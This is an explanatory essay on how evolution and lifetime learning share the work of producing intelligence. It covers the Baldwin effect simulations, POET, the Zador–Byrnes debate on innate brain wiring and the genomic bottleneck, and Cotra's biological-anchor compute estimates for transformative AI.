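In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that complicated instincts can evolve with the help of learning. Half an instinct seems useless on its own, but selection can favour it if the animal can learn the other half. Animals born with more of the instinct have less to learn, and over many generations the instinct may become complete. This is called the *Baldwin effect*. Turney distinguishes an early stage, when learning helps evolution, from a later one, when selection favours replacing learning with instinct because learning takes time and energy and involves mistakes. The replacement happens only if the environment stays stable for long enough.

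In the simulation, learning affects which organisms reproduce but not which genes they pass on, so the process only resembles the inheritance of learned traits. Suppose an organism has an open switch for connection 7 and learns to close it. Its child inherits an open switch and has to learn to close it again. The correct gene for connection 7 becomes common because other organisms had it from birth, found the correct network sooner and left more offspring. Hinton and Nowlan add that inheriting learned traits would be hard even if biology allowed it, because something would have to work out which change in the genes produces the learned change in the brain.

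The effect does not require every feature of Hinton and Nowlan's model. In *Genetic Assimilation and Canalisation in The Baldwin Effect*, Mills and Watson removed the open genes. Their organisms inherit 20 fixed settings, try out 1,024 randomly altered versions during life, and receive the average score of all of them. The organisms never have to recognise success, and their ability to vary never shrinks. In a typical run, the population found the solution after about 60 generations, while populations without this variation took more than 1,600 on average. Hinton and Nowlan's version without learning took over 3,000 generations on average, or about three million organisms.

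### Did anything become innate?

*Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2014) divides the Baldwin effect into two transitions: learning becomes valuable, and then genes specify what animals used to learn. In *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, Fontanari and Santos (2017) object that Hinton and Nowlan only demonstrated that evolution favours the ability to learn, which isn't very surprising when learning is almost the only way to score. Demonstrating the Baldwin effect would also require the open genes to disappear. In one of their own runs, an open gene had spread to the entire population by generation 91. Since the model has no mutation, no later organism could be born with the complete network.

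They then did the missing experiment, following at least 100,000 runs for each setting until the outcome was certain. With the 1987 settings, the fully correct set of genes took over in 16.7% of runs, after an average of 2,026 generations. They estimated the chance of this at about 1 in 10 million with only one guess per life, which earns no extra fitness under their formula. They concluded that the Baldwin effect happens in this model and that learning makes the innate solution about a million times more likely.

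The objection to the 1987 evidence is correct, but the factor of a million depends heavily on the starting genes used in the comparison. In the runs without learning, half of the starting genes were open, though open genes had become useless, and only a quarter were correct. If the population instead starts with no open genes and half of its genes correct, the curve that Fontanari and Santos fitted to their results gives a chance of about 14% without learning, close to the 16.7%. They also report that learning lowers the odds when few genes are open at the start. They found that a correct set of genes normally takes over once it appears, contrary to Hinton and Nowlan's belief that mating would break it up faster than it could spread.

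Learning clearly helps a population solve the problem sooner, but its benefit in making the solution innate is much less certain, and it can even hinder that. Fontanari and Santos found that an innate solution was most likely with about 256 (2⁸) guesses per life. With many more guesses, organisms with several open genes do almost as well as organisms with none, so selection only weakly favors better genes. The same could happen in an AI search, where a very good learning procedure might make good and bad designs score alike.

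### Selection and learning in one formula

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, describes both loops with the same mathematics. The Price equation keeps track of the average of some inherited number θ in a population:

change in average θ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ)

Here w is the number of copies an individual leaves, relative to the average, and Δθ is the change from the θ it started with to the θ it passes on. The covariance Cov(w, θ) is the part due to selection, which is positive when individuals with a high θ leave more copies. The copy-weighted average E(wΔθ) is the part due to changes in what individuals pass on.

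Suppose half the population starts at 2 and half at 4, so the average is 3. Those at 2 leave half the average number of copies, and those at 4 leave one and a half times the average. In the next generation a quarter are at 2 and three quarters are at 4, so selection alone has raised the average to 3.5.

Now suppose that everyone raises their number by 1 through learning during life, while w stays the same. The new average is still 3.5 if the offspring start from the original numbers, but 4.5 if they start from the learned ones. Frank calls these cases *nonheritable* and *heritable learning*. Hinton and Nowlan's organisms have nonheritable learning, which matters only because it changes w. An AI program can also make learning heritable by copying a trained network's weights into its successor.

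Frank rewrites the equation to show what selection has in common with gradient descent:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f is the slope of performance against θ, and M sets how far a given slope moves θ. The bias b covers other systematic changes, such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise. In the example, w rises by 1 as θ rises by 2, so f is 0.5. M is the variance of θ, which is 1, so M times f gives the increase of 0.5. Variation in a population therefore acts like the learning rate in the one-weight network, which also multiplied a slope to give each step of gradient descent.

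In these terms, the 1987 result is that learning makes f positive. Without learning, nearly all organisms have the same fitness, so f is zero and no amount of variation helps.

Frank says the equation is notation, not a hypothesis about the world. It holds for any population by definition, so it can't predict whether evolution or learning will contribute more in a particular system. It does show that an experimenter would have to measure how strongly performance depends on the design and how much of what one agent learns reaches the next.

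### Evolving networks that learn new tasks

Miconi's three-loop experiment is a nonheritable case, because each network starts with no learned changes. It is also more ambitious than the 20-switch simulation, since evolution has to produce a network that can learn a task that is new to it. Each trial has two signals, each on or off, and a task sets which of two answers is correct for each of the four combinations, so there are 16 possible tasks. Miconi held back the hardest, which is deciding whether the two signals were the same, and also removed its opposite so that the network couldn't just reverse a familiar answer. Evolution used the remaining 14.

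Each generation had 500 networks, and each network spent its 400-trial life on one randomly chosen task. A thousand generations add up to 500,000 lifetimes and 200 million trials. By the end, a network could learn the unseen task within a single life, from signals and rewards alone. Before evolution, networks hardly improved during their lives. When Miconi prevented the connections from changing during life, evolution failed even on the training tasks. He expected this from such small networks, although other researchers have trained networks that learn through their temporary activity alone.

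The networks needed evolution, lifetime learning and a learning rule that Miconi chose himself. The rule randomly disturbs the activity of neurons, then uses the reward to strengthen or weaken the connections involved. Evolution chose about 4,900 starting weights and 4,900 numbers for how readily each connection changes. Byrnes would probably call this tuning inside a human design, but the network didn't learn without it. Miconi also couldn't find any obvious structure in the evolved numbers, and Byrnes expects this kind of opacity when an outer loop does most of the designing. The tasks are very simple, and Miconi accepts that they may be closer to learning to memorise than to learning to learn.

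### Evolving the obstacle course

Miconi's outer loop makes many slightly altered copies of a network, scores them, and moves the original towards the alterations that did well. This method is called an evolution strategy, and *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) uses it as the inner loop. A procedure that resembles evolution can therefore serve as either loop. POET's outer loop changes the training environment, so POET is an early attempt at Clune's third pillar.

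The agents are simulated two-legged walkers, each controlled by a small neural network. They cross a two-dimensional course that can include gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. A walker earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230.

POET starts with flat ground and an untrained walker, and then repeats three operations:

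1. It randomly alters courses whose walkers score at least 200. It keeps a new course only if the walker it starts with scores between 50 and 300 there, so that the course is neither hopeless nor trivial, and it gives priority to unfamiliar courses.
2. It trains every walker on its own course.
3. It tries walkers on each other's courses and replaces the resident if a newcomer does better. The newcomer brings its trained weights along, so this is heritable learning.

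Up to 20 courses are active at a time. Wang and colleagues did three main runs, each taking about ten days on 256 processor cores.

To find out whether the outer loop mattered, the researchers trained new walkers directly on each of five courses that POET had generated and solved. They used the same training method, with five attempts per course and up to 16,000 steps per attempt. The best score on any course was 39.6, and the best on the course with high stumps was 13.6. The walkers had learned to stop in front of obstacles to avoid the penalty for falling.

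Wang and colleagues also tried an ordinary curriculum, which starts on flat ground and gradually makes the course more like the target course. This often worked at the lowest of three difficulty levels but fell well short at the two higher ones. In POET, walkers often improved by a less direct route, through transfers between courses. One walker learned to shuffle along flat ground on its knees. A copy of it, placed on a course with small stumps, had to learn to stand up. After POET moved that copy back to the flat course, it eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the kneeling walker after the same amount of training. Each run included nearly 19,000 attempts to replace a course's walker with one from another course, and about half succeeded. In three further runs without any transfers, POET solved no courses at the highest difficulty level.

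In the 1987 model, learning helped evolution by making partial progress toward the solution raise fitness. In POET, the outer loop helps learning in a similar way, by finding courses on which a small improvement in walking earns a higher score. Each loop can therefore help the other, and the failure of one by itself doesn't show that the other must be the main source of intelligence.

The comparison favors POET, however. Wang and colleagues chose target courses that POET had already solved, and they acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. The curriculum got as many training steps as POET had spent on the target course and its direct ancestors, not counting the steps spent on other branches. With 20 active courses and 25,200 rounds, a full run could use about 500,000 training steps. Nobody gave direct training that many steps, so the experiment shows that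 the route matters but not that searching for routes takes little compute.

People also set the limits of the search by choosing the kinds of obstacle, the walker's body, the reward and the thresholds for keeping a course. *Enhanced POET* (2020), the follow-up, describes the original as still struggling to balance creativity with optimisation.

### Why the results don't scale up

These models are good evidence of how the loops can interact, since an experimenter can switch one off and observe the effect, but they are poor evidence of which loop would dominate in a large AI system, because the experimenters set how much each could do. Hinton and Nowlan allowed 1,000 guesses, for example, and Miconi allowed 400 trials. Changing the starting shares of correct and open genes can raise Fontanari and Santos's factor of a million to 10²⁴ or reduce it to below one.

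The outcome also depends on the number of genes and the size of the population. Fontanari and Santos found that the innate solution stays about equally likely if the population doubles for every five extra genes. If that pattern continued, going from 20 genes to 120 would require a billion organisms instead of a thousand. A present-day neural network can have billions of weights, but it learns by gradient descent, which is far better than random guessing, so there is no obvious way to apply the simulation's numbers to it.

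Hinton and Nowlan also noted that learning greatly helps evolution only where the search would be hard without it. If the space of designs already has gentle slopes, the Baldwin effect is of little interest. Their landscape, with its single spike, is an extreme case of a hard search. *Evolving Self-taught Neural Networks* (2019) describes later work by Giles Mayley in which learning also guided evolution across landscapes with many peaks, so the effect doesn't depend on the spike. But nobody knows which kind of landscape the designs of capable AI systems form.

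The genome in the 1987 simulation can also encode the complete answer, so instinct could in principle replace learning altogether. That isn't possible in the genomic bottleneck model, where genes can store only a small part of what a brain needs.

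## What animals and genomes show

Hinton and Nowlan's organisms could inherit a complete solution because each had one gene for each of its 20 connections. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, and the human genome has only about three billion letters, so people can't inherit their connections that way. There are two very different ideas about what they inherit instead.

One view is that evolution packed a great deal of behaviour into compact rules for wiring the brain. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019) that most of what animals do comes from their genomes and not from clever learning. If he is right, the outer loop stored much of an animal's competence directly. The other view, which Byrnes defends in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), is that evolution supplied a good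 learner and some drives, and left most of the brain with nothing useful in it at the start. In that case, the outer loop mostly built the equipment for an inner loop.

### Zador's case for innate behaviour

Zador thinks most animals have too little time to learn everything they can do. One system that answers questions about images learned from more than ten million labelled examples. A child who asked one question every second, day and night, would need almost four months to collect that many answers, so many AI researchers concluded that children must have a much better way of learning from unlabelled experience. Zador thinks even that would not be enough for most animals, which have far less time than children do. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and a spider is ready to hunt as soon as it is born.

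Closely related species of deer mouse dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. Mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. This rules out parental teaching as the source of the difference, but not practice.

Selection should favour inborn skills, other things being equal. Zador imagines two species that end up equally capable, except that one has 98% of its adult ability at birth and the other has 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. More of the first species will survive that month. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a later paper with Zador as a co-author, put this into a formula. In each period an animal survives with probability

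1 − α(1 − c)

where c is the share of a task it gets right and α is how much the task matters for survival. With α at 0.1, a newborn that gets 94% right has a 99.4% chance of surviving the period, while one that guesses among ten answers has a 91% chance. In their simulation, the animals with high innate ability replaced the ones that had to learn everything within several dozen generations. Shuvaev and colleagues admit that this model can't explain why mammals stay helpless for so long after birth.

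Part of the explanation may be that learning can eventually produce better performance, especially when the surroundings change within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are. Zador gives the example of place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that become active when an animal is at a particular spot. Rat pups form a map with these cells the first time they explore outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps is innate, but the animal learns a new map for each new place. He calls the innate part a scaffolding, and suggests that human language may work similarly. He calls humans an outlier because they spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal, so his claim that most behaviour is innate is weakest for humans, the species that AI developers most want to match.

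### Byrnes's case for learning from scratch

Byrnes thinks that more than 90% of the human brain by volume *learns from scratch*. A part of the brain learns from scratch if its outputs help the animal no more often than chance until that part has learned something during the animal's life. He puts the cortex, striatum and cerebellum in this group, which he calls the Learning Subsystem. He defines the cortex broadly, to include the hippocampus and part of the amygdala. He originally estimated 96%, but lowered the figure in 2024 after deciding that he had included some regions without good enough reason.

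Byrnes calls the rest of the brain, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, the Steering Subsystem. It works from birth and contains ready-made reactions, such as a circuit in mice that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to a circuit for running away. Zador presumably means this kind of innate response when he mentions that mice react defensively to looming shapes. The example fits both accounts, because Byrnes accepts that animals have instincts and denies only that the cortex has them.

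Learning from scratch is also compatible with a large genetic contribution to the cortex. The genome has to supply the learning rule, a large-scale wiring plan, a procedure for turning what the cortex has learned into output, and settings such as how fast each region learns at each age. Byrnes says that even 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex would fit his definition of learning from scratch, though he doesn't believe there are that many. Similarly, an untrained neural network's architecture may be elaborate and may make some patterns much easier to learn than others, but its outputs are useless until training changes its weights.

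Some innate behaviour may depend on learning. Byrnes imagines a bird that is born able to judge whether a song sounds right but doesn't know how to sing one. It can learn by trial and error, and since every bird of the species has the same standard, they all end up singing much the same song. An observer would correctly call the song innate, although each bird had to learn it. The deer mice could be similar. If a species inherited a liking for long tunnels, a foster mother wouldn't change it, and the young mouse could still learn how to dig one.

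*The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an article in Asterisk by a writer who has worked on this subject since 2016, describes a related proposal. Evolution may have built many specialised *cost functions*, measures of error that learning tries to reduce, and these might train different parts of the cortex in what a species needs. The genome would then influence what an animal knows by setting what its brain practises.

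Byrnes criticises Zador for discussing innateness in the brain as a whole without considering that the cortex and the brainstem might differ completely in how much is innate. The criticism is fair, because a small brainstem may be responsible for many innate behaviours, so counting those behaviours can't establish how much of the cortex starts out useful.

### How much a genome can hold

A genome can specify every connection in a small enough brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so there are 302², or about 91,000, possible connections between them, and recording whether each one exists takes one bit. Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that the worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits, enough to store the full set of connections about 2,000 times.

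The human genome is far too small for this. Each of its three billion letters is one of four, so it holds about six billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. Zador counts 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. To name one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹) bits, which is about 37, so a complete list of connections needs

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Shuvaev and colleagues do a rougher calculation for the cortex alone. They estimate a billion bits in the genome and at least 10¹⁵ in the list, and also find a gap of five to six orders of magnitude. They and Zador call this mismatch the *genomic bottleneck*.

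The calculation rules out a stored list of connections and very little else. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is one short sentence, but it specifies the connections in a grid of any size. Zador's more interesting example is an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. This instruction is also short, and following it would produce a very capable network, but it is an instruction to learn, so it fits Byrnes's account at least as well as Zador's. Both accounts rely on short instructions that produce large brains, so we can't tell which kind of instruction the genome contains by counting bits.

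The human genome's six billion bits, about a gigabyte, could hold more than a hundred million words of plain text. Much of the genome is needed for other things, such as building a liver, but there could still be room for many instincts. Zador adds that genomes can grow much longer than ours, since the marbled lungfish has one more than 40 times the size. He takes this as a hint that a small genome may be an advantage, because it forces evolution to keep general rules and drop the details. This evidence is weak, since the extra length may just be repeated sequences.

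The length of the list also overstates how much a brain knows. Suppose a neuron could connect to any of 1,000 similar neighbours equally well. Naming the one it reached takes 37 bits, but about ten of those only record which of the 1,000 it was. If thousands of neurons follow the same pattern, the useful part needs writing down only once. Some real wiring looks accidental at this scale. Byrnes mentions that genetically identical fruit flies differ in the connections of their Kenyon cells, which take part in learning. So 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits is the size of a description, and the factor of 600,000 doesn't measure the ratio of learned to innate knowledge.

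### A small network that builds a large one

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a small genome could encode the wiring for a skill. A large network, the counterpart of the brain, does the task. A much smaller network, the counterpart of the genome, produces the large network's weights. Every neuron in the large network has a label of zeros and ones, loosely modelled on the molecules by which real neurons recognise each other. For every pair of neurons, the small network takes their labels and outputs the strength of the connection between them.

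The researchers trained the two networks in turns:

1. They trained the large network on the task for a while.
2. They trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights as well as it could.
3. They used the small network to generate a new large network, and started again from there.

After 500 rounds, they measured how well a freshly generated network did before any training of its own. A network with random weights classifies about 10% of images correctly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories.

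| Task | Numbers in the large network | Numbers in the small network | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after ordinary full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| MNIST | 636,010 | 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network can therefore be good at a task before any training of its own, even when its genome is hundreds of times too small to list its weights. Shuffling the generated weights for MNIST reduced performance to chance, so the skill depended on which connection got which weight.

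The CIFAR-10 networks' innate skill let them start at a higher level, but they then followed the same learning curve as an initially untrained network that had reached that level. Compression by itself guaranteed a head start but not faster learning. This is in tension with Zador's 2019 argument that structured wiring at birth lets animals learn very rapidly.

The results on new tasks were mixed. A network whose genome came from handwritten digits learned to classify pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than a network with random weights, as if it first had to forget the digits. Transfer from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers worked much better. Copying all the trained weights cut the training needed from about 20 passes through the data to one, and the compressed version did equally well with 92 times fewer numbers. When Shuvaev and colleagues transferred only the first layer,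 the compressed version reached 50% correct after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights. The early layers seem to contain features useful for many kinds of image, while the last ones are specific to the old categories.

Compression helped most clearly in HalfCheetah, a simulation of a running animal. Networks that started from random weights often found odd ways to earn the reward, such as tumbling or sliding along upside down. Networks generated from a compressed genome ran normally. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, the compressed networks did badly at first but recovered much faster than direct copies of ordinary trained networks, which had to unlearn their odd ways of moving. The HalfCheetah genome was only 4.9 times smaller than the network. In the video game BeamRider, where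 the network had 3.3 million weights, initial performance stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression.

These results concern storage and provide little evidence about whether evolution could have found such a genome, because both loops used gradient descent and the small network learned directly from weights that the large one had acquired in training. In Frank's terms this is heritable learning, which Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge is biologically unrealistic. They chose it for efficiency and expect natural selection to have a similar net effect, partly through the Baldwin effect. Producing the innate skill also took a lot of training. The 500 rounds on MNIST add up to about 83 passes through the data, compared with about 20 for an ordinary network, and the CIFAR-10 version needed 5,000 rounds.

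Digits may also be too easy a test. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (Barabási, Beynon and colleagues, 2023) used a different genome, in which simulated genes are active in different places on a grid of neurons and a table of interactions between genes sets the connection strengths. Training changed these wiring rules, never the weights directly. The network got more than 80% of MNIST digits right at roughly 4,000-fold compression, or around 160 numbers for the whole network. But for networks with a hidden layer, building the weights from a fixed set of random patterns, with no biology in it, worked about equally well. The high compression may therefore be due more to how easy MNIST is than to the genome. The 76% on CIFAR-10 is better evidence, though the researchers gave that network a convolutional architecture, which already suits images.

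### Newborns, covered eyes and the uniform cortex

The experiment shows that Zador's account could be true of any part of the brain, including the cortex. Finding out whether the cortex actually starts with useful wiring requires studying animals.

According to Zador, human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and monkeys that grew up without seeing any faces prefer them at first sight. He concludes that some of the circuitry for faces is innate and that each animal then learns particular faces. On Byrnes's hypothesis, the initial preference must come from outside the cortex, probably from the brainstem, which has its own circuits for vision. A crude preference there would be enough to point the eyes at faces, which would give the cortex examples to learn from. Both explanations fit the behaviour, so choosing between them would require finding out which part of the brain produces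 the preference.

Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who claim that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. If they are right, many studies of newborns' abilities were really studies of the brainstem. Byrnes also doubts some reports of what newborns can do. According to two well-regarded books, newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, but they also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music.

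He also argues that older babies could have learned a lot, since a three-month-old has been awake for about four million seconds. Even a newborn may have learned something in the womb. These cautions are reasonable, but together they make the hypothesis hard to refute, because any early skill could be attributed to the brainstem, early learning or a flawed experiment.

A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed evidence that avoids most of these problems. In animals whose eyelids have been closed since before they could see, neurons in the visual cortex still respond selectively to lines at particular angles, and the inputs from the two eyes are already separate. The commenter also asked why evolution would leave such things to learning, when edges have existed as long as eyes have.

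Byrnes asked whether this remains true without *retinal waves*, bursts of activity that the retina produces by itself before the eyes open. The commenter replied that blocking the waves disrupts the cortex about as badly as being born without eyes. In mice with a mutation that weakens the pattern of the waves, neurons respond abnormally and the animals fail to follow moving stripes. These claims come from a forum discussion. If they are accurate, they complicate both positions, because the cortex is useful before it has seen anything, as Zador would expect, but becomes useful partly through activity, as Byrnes would expect. Byrnes suggests that the waves may work as fake sensory data, which would mean that evolution supplied training material as part of the design.

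The commenter thought it made little sense to ask whether the cortex starts out random, because nobody can say when it starts. Neurons migrate, form connections and lose them again while activity is already changing the circuit. A brain may therefore have no clear starting point like the one a machine learning model has before training.

Another line of evidence is that the adult cortex is similar throughout, even though it handles vision, hearing, movement, language and planning. Zador notes that the wiring for vision is quite similar to the wiring for hearing. Byrnes goes further and thinks that every part runs more or less the same algorithm with different settings, inputs and targets. It would be hard to explain how one algorithm does so many jobs unless each region learns its own. He also points out that three-layer and six-layer cortex shade into each other gradually. This is much easier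 to explain if they are variations of one learning algorithm than if they are two unrelated programs.

The commenter agreed that uniformity is a useful idea but listed differences in thickness and development between regions. Byrnes counts these as settings. He may be right, but the more differences count as settings, the less the word "uniform" rules out. His strongest argument for learning from scratch concerns the cerebellum, where about 50 billion tiny neurons appear to mix incoming signals at random on a small scale. If the mixing is random, evolution can't have fixed in advance what any mixed signal will mean, so whatever receives the signals has to learn. He thinks parts of the cortex also mix signals this way. The commenter objected that neighbouring neurons in the cortex often carry similar signals, so evolution could build on the general layout even if the exact connections varied.

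Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from how well the hypothesis has helped him explain other facts about the brain. That is a good reason for him to keep using it, but it gives other people less to check, so the newborn evidence and the random mixing deserve more weight. On balance, they make it more likely that the cortex learns most of its skills than that it starts with them, though the closed-eye results suggest that it starts with more structure than an untrained network.

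### How evolution and learning share the work

Even if Byrnes is right about 90% of the brain, it doesn't follow that evolution contributed only 10% of an animal's intelligence. Evolution produced the brainstem's reactions, the drives, the learning rule and the plan of the cortex, and perhaps some practice data for the eyes. Learning supplied what varies between lives or is too detailed for a genome, such as the streets of a town and the words of a language. No animal has ever had one contribution without the other, so biologists can't assign a percentage to each.

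The human genome puts an upper limit on how complicated a good learner has to be, because all the instructions for building a human one fit into less than a gigabyte. This only slightly supports the argument that engineers could write a learning algorithm themselves, because a gigabyte of code is still far more than a person could take in. A uniform cortex would support it more, since anyone who understood one region well would be close to understanding the others. Byrnes concedes that the cortex has about 180 distinguishable areas and that their arrangement may be complicated. He expects that some of this structure only speeds up learning, and notes that infants sometimes recover completely from brain damage.

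Engineers can also copy parts of what evolution found without repeating its search. Zador gives the example of convolutional networks, whose inventors were partly inspired by the visual cortex. He would like to see more such borrowing, especially in the large-scale wiring of networks. Byrnes expects that future engineers could take the layout of the cortex from neuroscience papers instead of rediscovering it.

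AI developers can avoid the genomic bottleneck by copying a trained network's weights into its successor. Zador suspects that this loses a benefit of the bottleneck, because it keeps general rules and discards habits that suited only one situation. In the running simulation, the full copies kept their bad habits and the compressed ones didn't, which is a small piece of evidence that he is right.

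## What estimates of computation and information imply

Researchers have estimated how much computation evolution and learning each used, although nobody can divide an animal's intelligence into a share for each. If evolution's search took only a little more computation than a child's brain performs while growing up, an AI developer could feasibly repeat it. If it took vastly more, developers will need a much better search or designs made by people.

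Cotra (2020) worked out both figures in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, using several biological quantities as reference points, or *anchors*. Her unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers.

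### Two anchors, 17 orders of magnitude apart

Virtually all animals have neurons, so Cotra dates the first ones to the time when animals split off from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. To estimate how much computation went on in each second, she looks at nematodes, tiny worms so numerous that their nervous systems together do about as much as the brains of all living people. There may be 10²¹ of them, and she allows each one 10,000 FLOP per second. She assumes that this total was typical of the whole period:

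10²¹ worms × 10⁴ FLOP per second = 10²⁵ FLOP per second

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP

For the lifetime anchor, she assumes that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and that a person takes about 32 years, or 10⁹ seconds, to reach peak productivity:

10⁹ seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second = 10²⁴ FLOP

Cotra doesn't expect an AI system to learn as efficiently as a child. By her count, GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Babies may also start with useful expectations about faces, language and physics that a machine would have to learn. She therefore multiplied the raw figure by about 1,000, a choice she calls somewhat arbitrary, and got a median of 10²⁷. That still implied a fair chance that the training runs of 2019 were large enough to produce transformative AI, in which case some company would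 probably have built it. She therefore ruled out most of the low values, which raised the median to 10²⁸. A summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives 10²⁷ as the unadjusted lifetime figure, but that number includes the factor of 1,000.

Epoch AI's summary includes one of the largest published estimates for a real training run, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in 2025. Developers seldom publish such figures, and newer models may have used more.

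| Quantity | FLOP | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar's training | 10²³ | 1/5,000 |
| One human lifetime, raw | 10²⁴ | 1/500 |
| PaLM's training | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1/200 |
| Grok 4's training | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| Lifetime anchor, multiplied by 1,000 | 10²⁷ | 2 times |
| Lifetime anchor, after ruling out low values | 10²⁸ | 20 times |
| Evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | 200 trillion times |

Training PaLM took more computation than Cotra's raw lifetime figure, but PaLM did not transform the economy. Either the brain computes more than Cotra assumed, or its design gets more out of each operation than PaLM's did.

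The lifetime anchor estimates the computation the inner loop needs once someone already has a good design. The evolution anchor includes the computation needed to find that design, and counts only what was done by the nervous systems of the animals whose survival tested the candidates. Cotra considers neither anchor the best guide. She gives 5% probability to the lifetime anchor, 10% to the evolution anchor, and another 10% to the possibility that even evolution's total isn't enough. She puts the rest on estimates between the two anchors.

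### Objections to the evolution anchor

An animal's neurons respond to its surroundings, so rerunning evolution requires simulating those surroundings as well as the neurons. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, compares this to AlphaGo, a Go-playing program whose developers had to keep track of the board as well as the network. He doesn't know how big a world intelligent life needs. The video game Minecraft runs on a computer that performs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, while simulating a planet with a realistic atmosphere might take far more computation than any supercomputer can provide.

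Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected objections like this one and tried to quantify each. Running a Minecraft computer for all of evolution would add 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and running the hardware for one simulation of the atmosphere would add at least 4 × 10²⁹. Both are negligible next to the anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP.

This understates the computation a simulated world would need, because a home computer can't run Minecraft for 10²¹ worms at once. Cotra's figure allows each worm's brain 10,000 FLOP per second, so the world will take more computation than the brains if it needs more than that for each worm. If every worm needed its own copy of Minecraft, the total would be about 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. The size of this objection therefore depends on how many animals can share a world and how much detail each one needs, which nobody knows. Ahuja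 and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the simplest world that would be enough and made little progress. They also noted that using a smaller world with fewer animals would turn the estimate of what evolution did into a guess about what might be enough.

Simulating the whole Earth gives much larger numbers. A blogger called Meandering Moose allowed one FLOP per second for every atom in ten billion people, multiplied by a million for other life and the environment, and got 10⁶⁰. Ahuja and Schmidt think one FLOP per atom is too low and the factor of a million arbitrary. Ege Erdil started from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun and the theoretical minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. After allowing for inefficiencies, he got 10⁴⁵. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the efficiency of the human body or the human brain, which lowered the total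 to 2 × 10⁴⁰ or 6 × 10⁴⁰. These totals are close to Cotra's number, but the agreement is weak evidence because both methods rely on an estimate of how much computation a brain does. They also leave out the computation needed to simulate the environment, and simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself uses.

*Biological anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* argues that nobody knows how to write down a search space that contains a design capable of general intelligence and that a program can search efficiently. Evolution's space included brains with complicated wiring that changes during life. A developer with 10⁴¹ FLOP and the wrong space would not find such a design, so Lin doubts that the anchor is a real upper bound.

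The anchor also looks too high for other reasons. The number of worms depends on how many the habitat can feed, and a search designed to save computation would use far fewer. Survival is also a noisy test, since a flood kills good and bad designs alike, while a developer can test directly for the ability that matters. Cotra notes that AlphaStar's entire training used less computation than animals' nervous systems performed in one second. If developers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals, but it played StarCraft very well. This is good evidence that gradient descent is more efficient than natural selection at some tasks, though playing StarCraft is a much narrower ability than those evolution produced.

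Nobody has estimated evolution's inefficiency in FLOP. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the critics in Ahuja and Schmidt's collection, cut the evolution anchor's probability from 10% to 3% because of this inefficiency. Cotra knew about the problem but did not adjust the anchor for it, to roughly compensate for things she had omitted, such as the computation needed to simulate DNA.

### The planets where evolution failed

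Ahuja and Schmidt also discuss an argument from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's paper *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* People can only study the history of a planet where evolution produced someone to study it. Suppose that one suitable planet in a million produces intelligent life. Its inhabitants will see one attempt and one success, as they would if success were certain. A developer who reran their history would need about a million attempts, which raises the computation required from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

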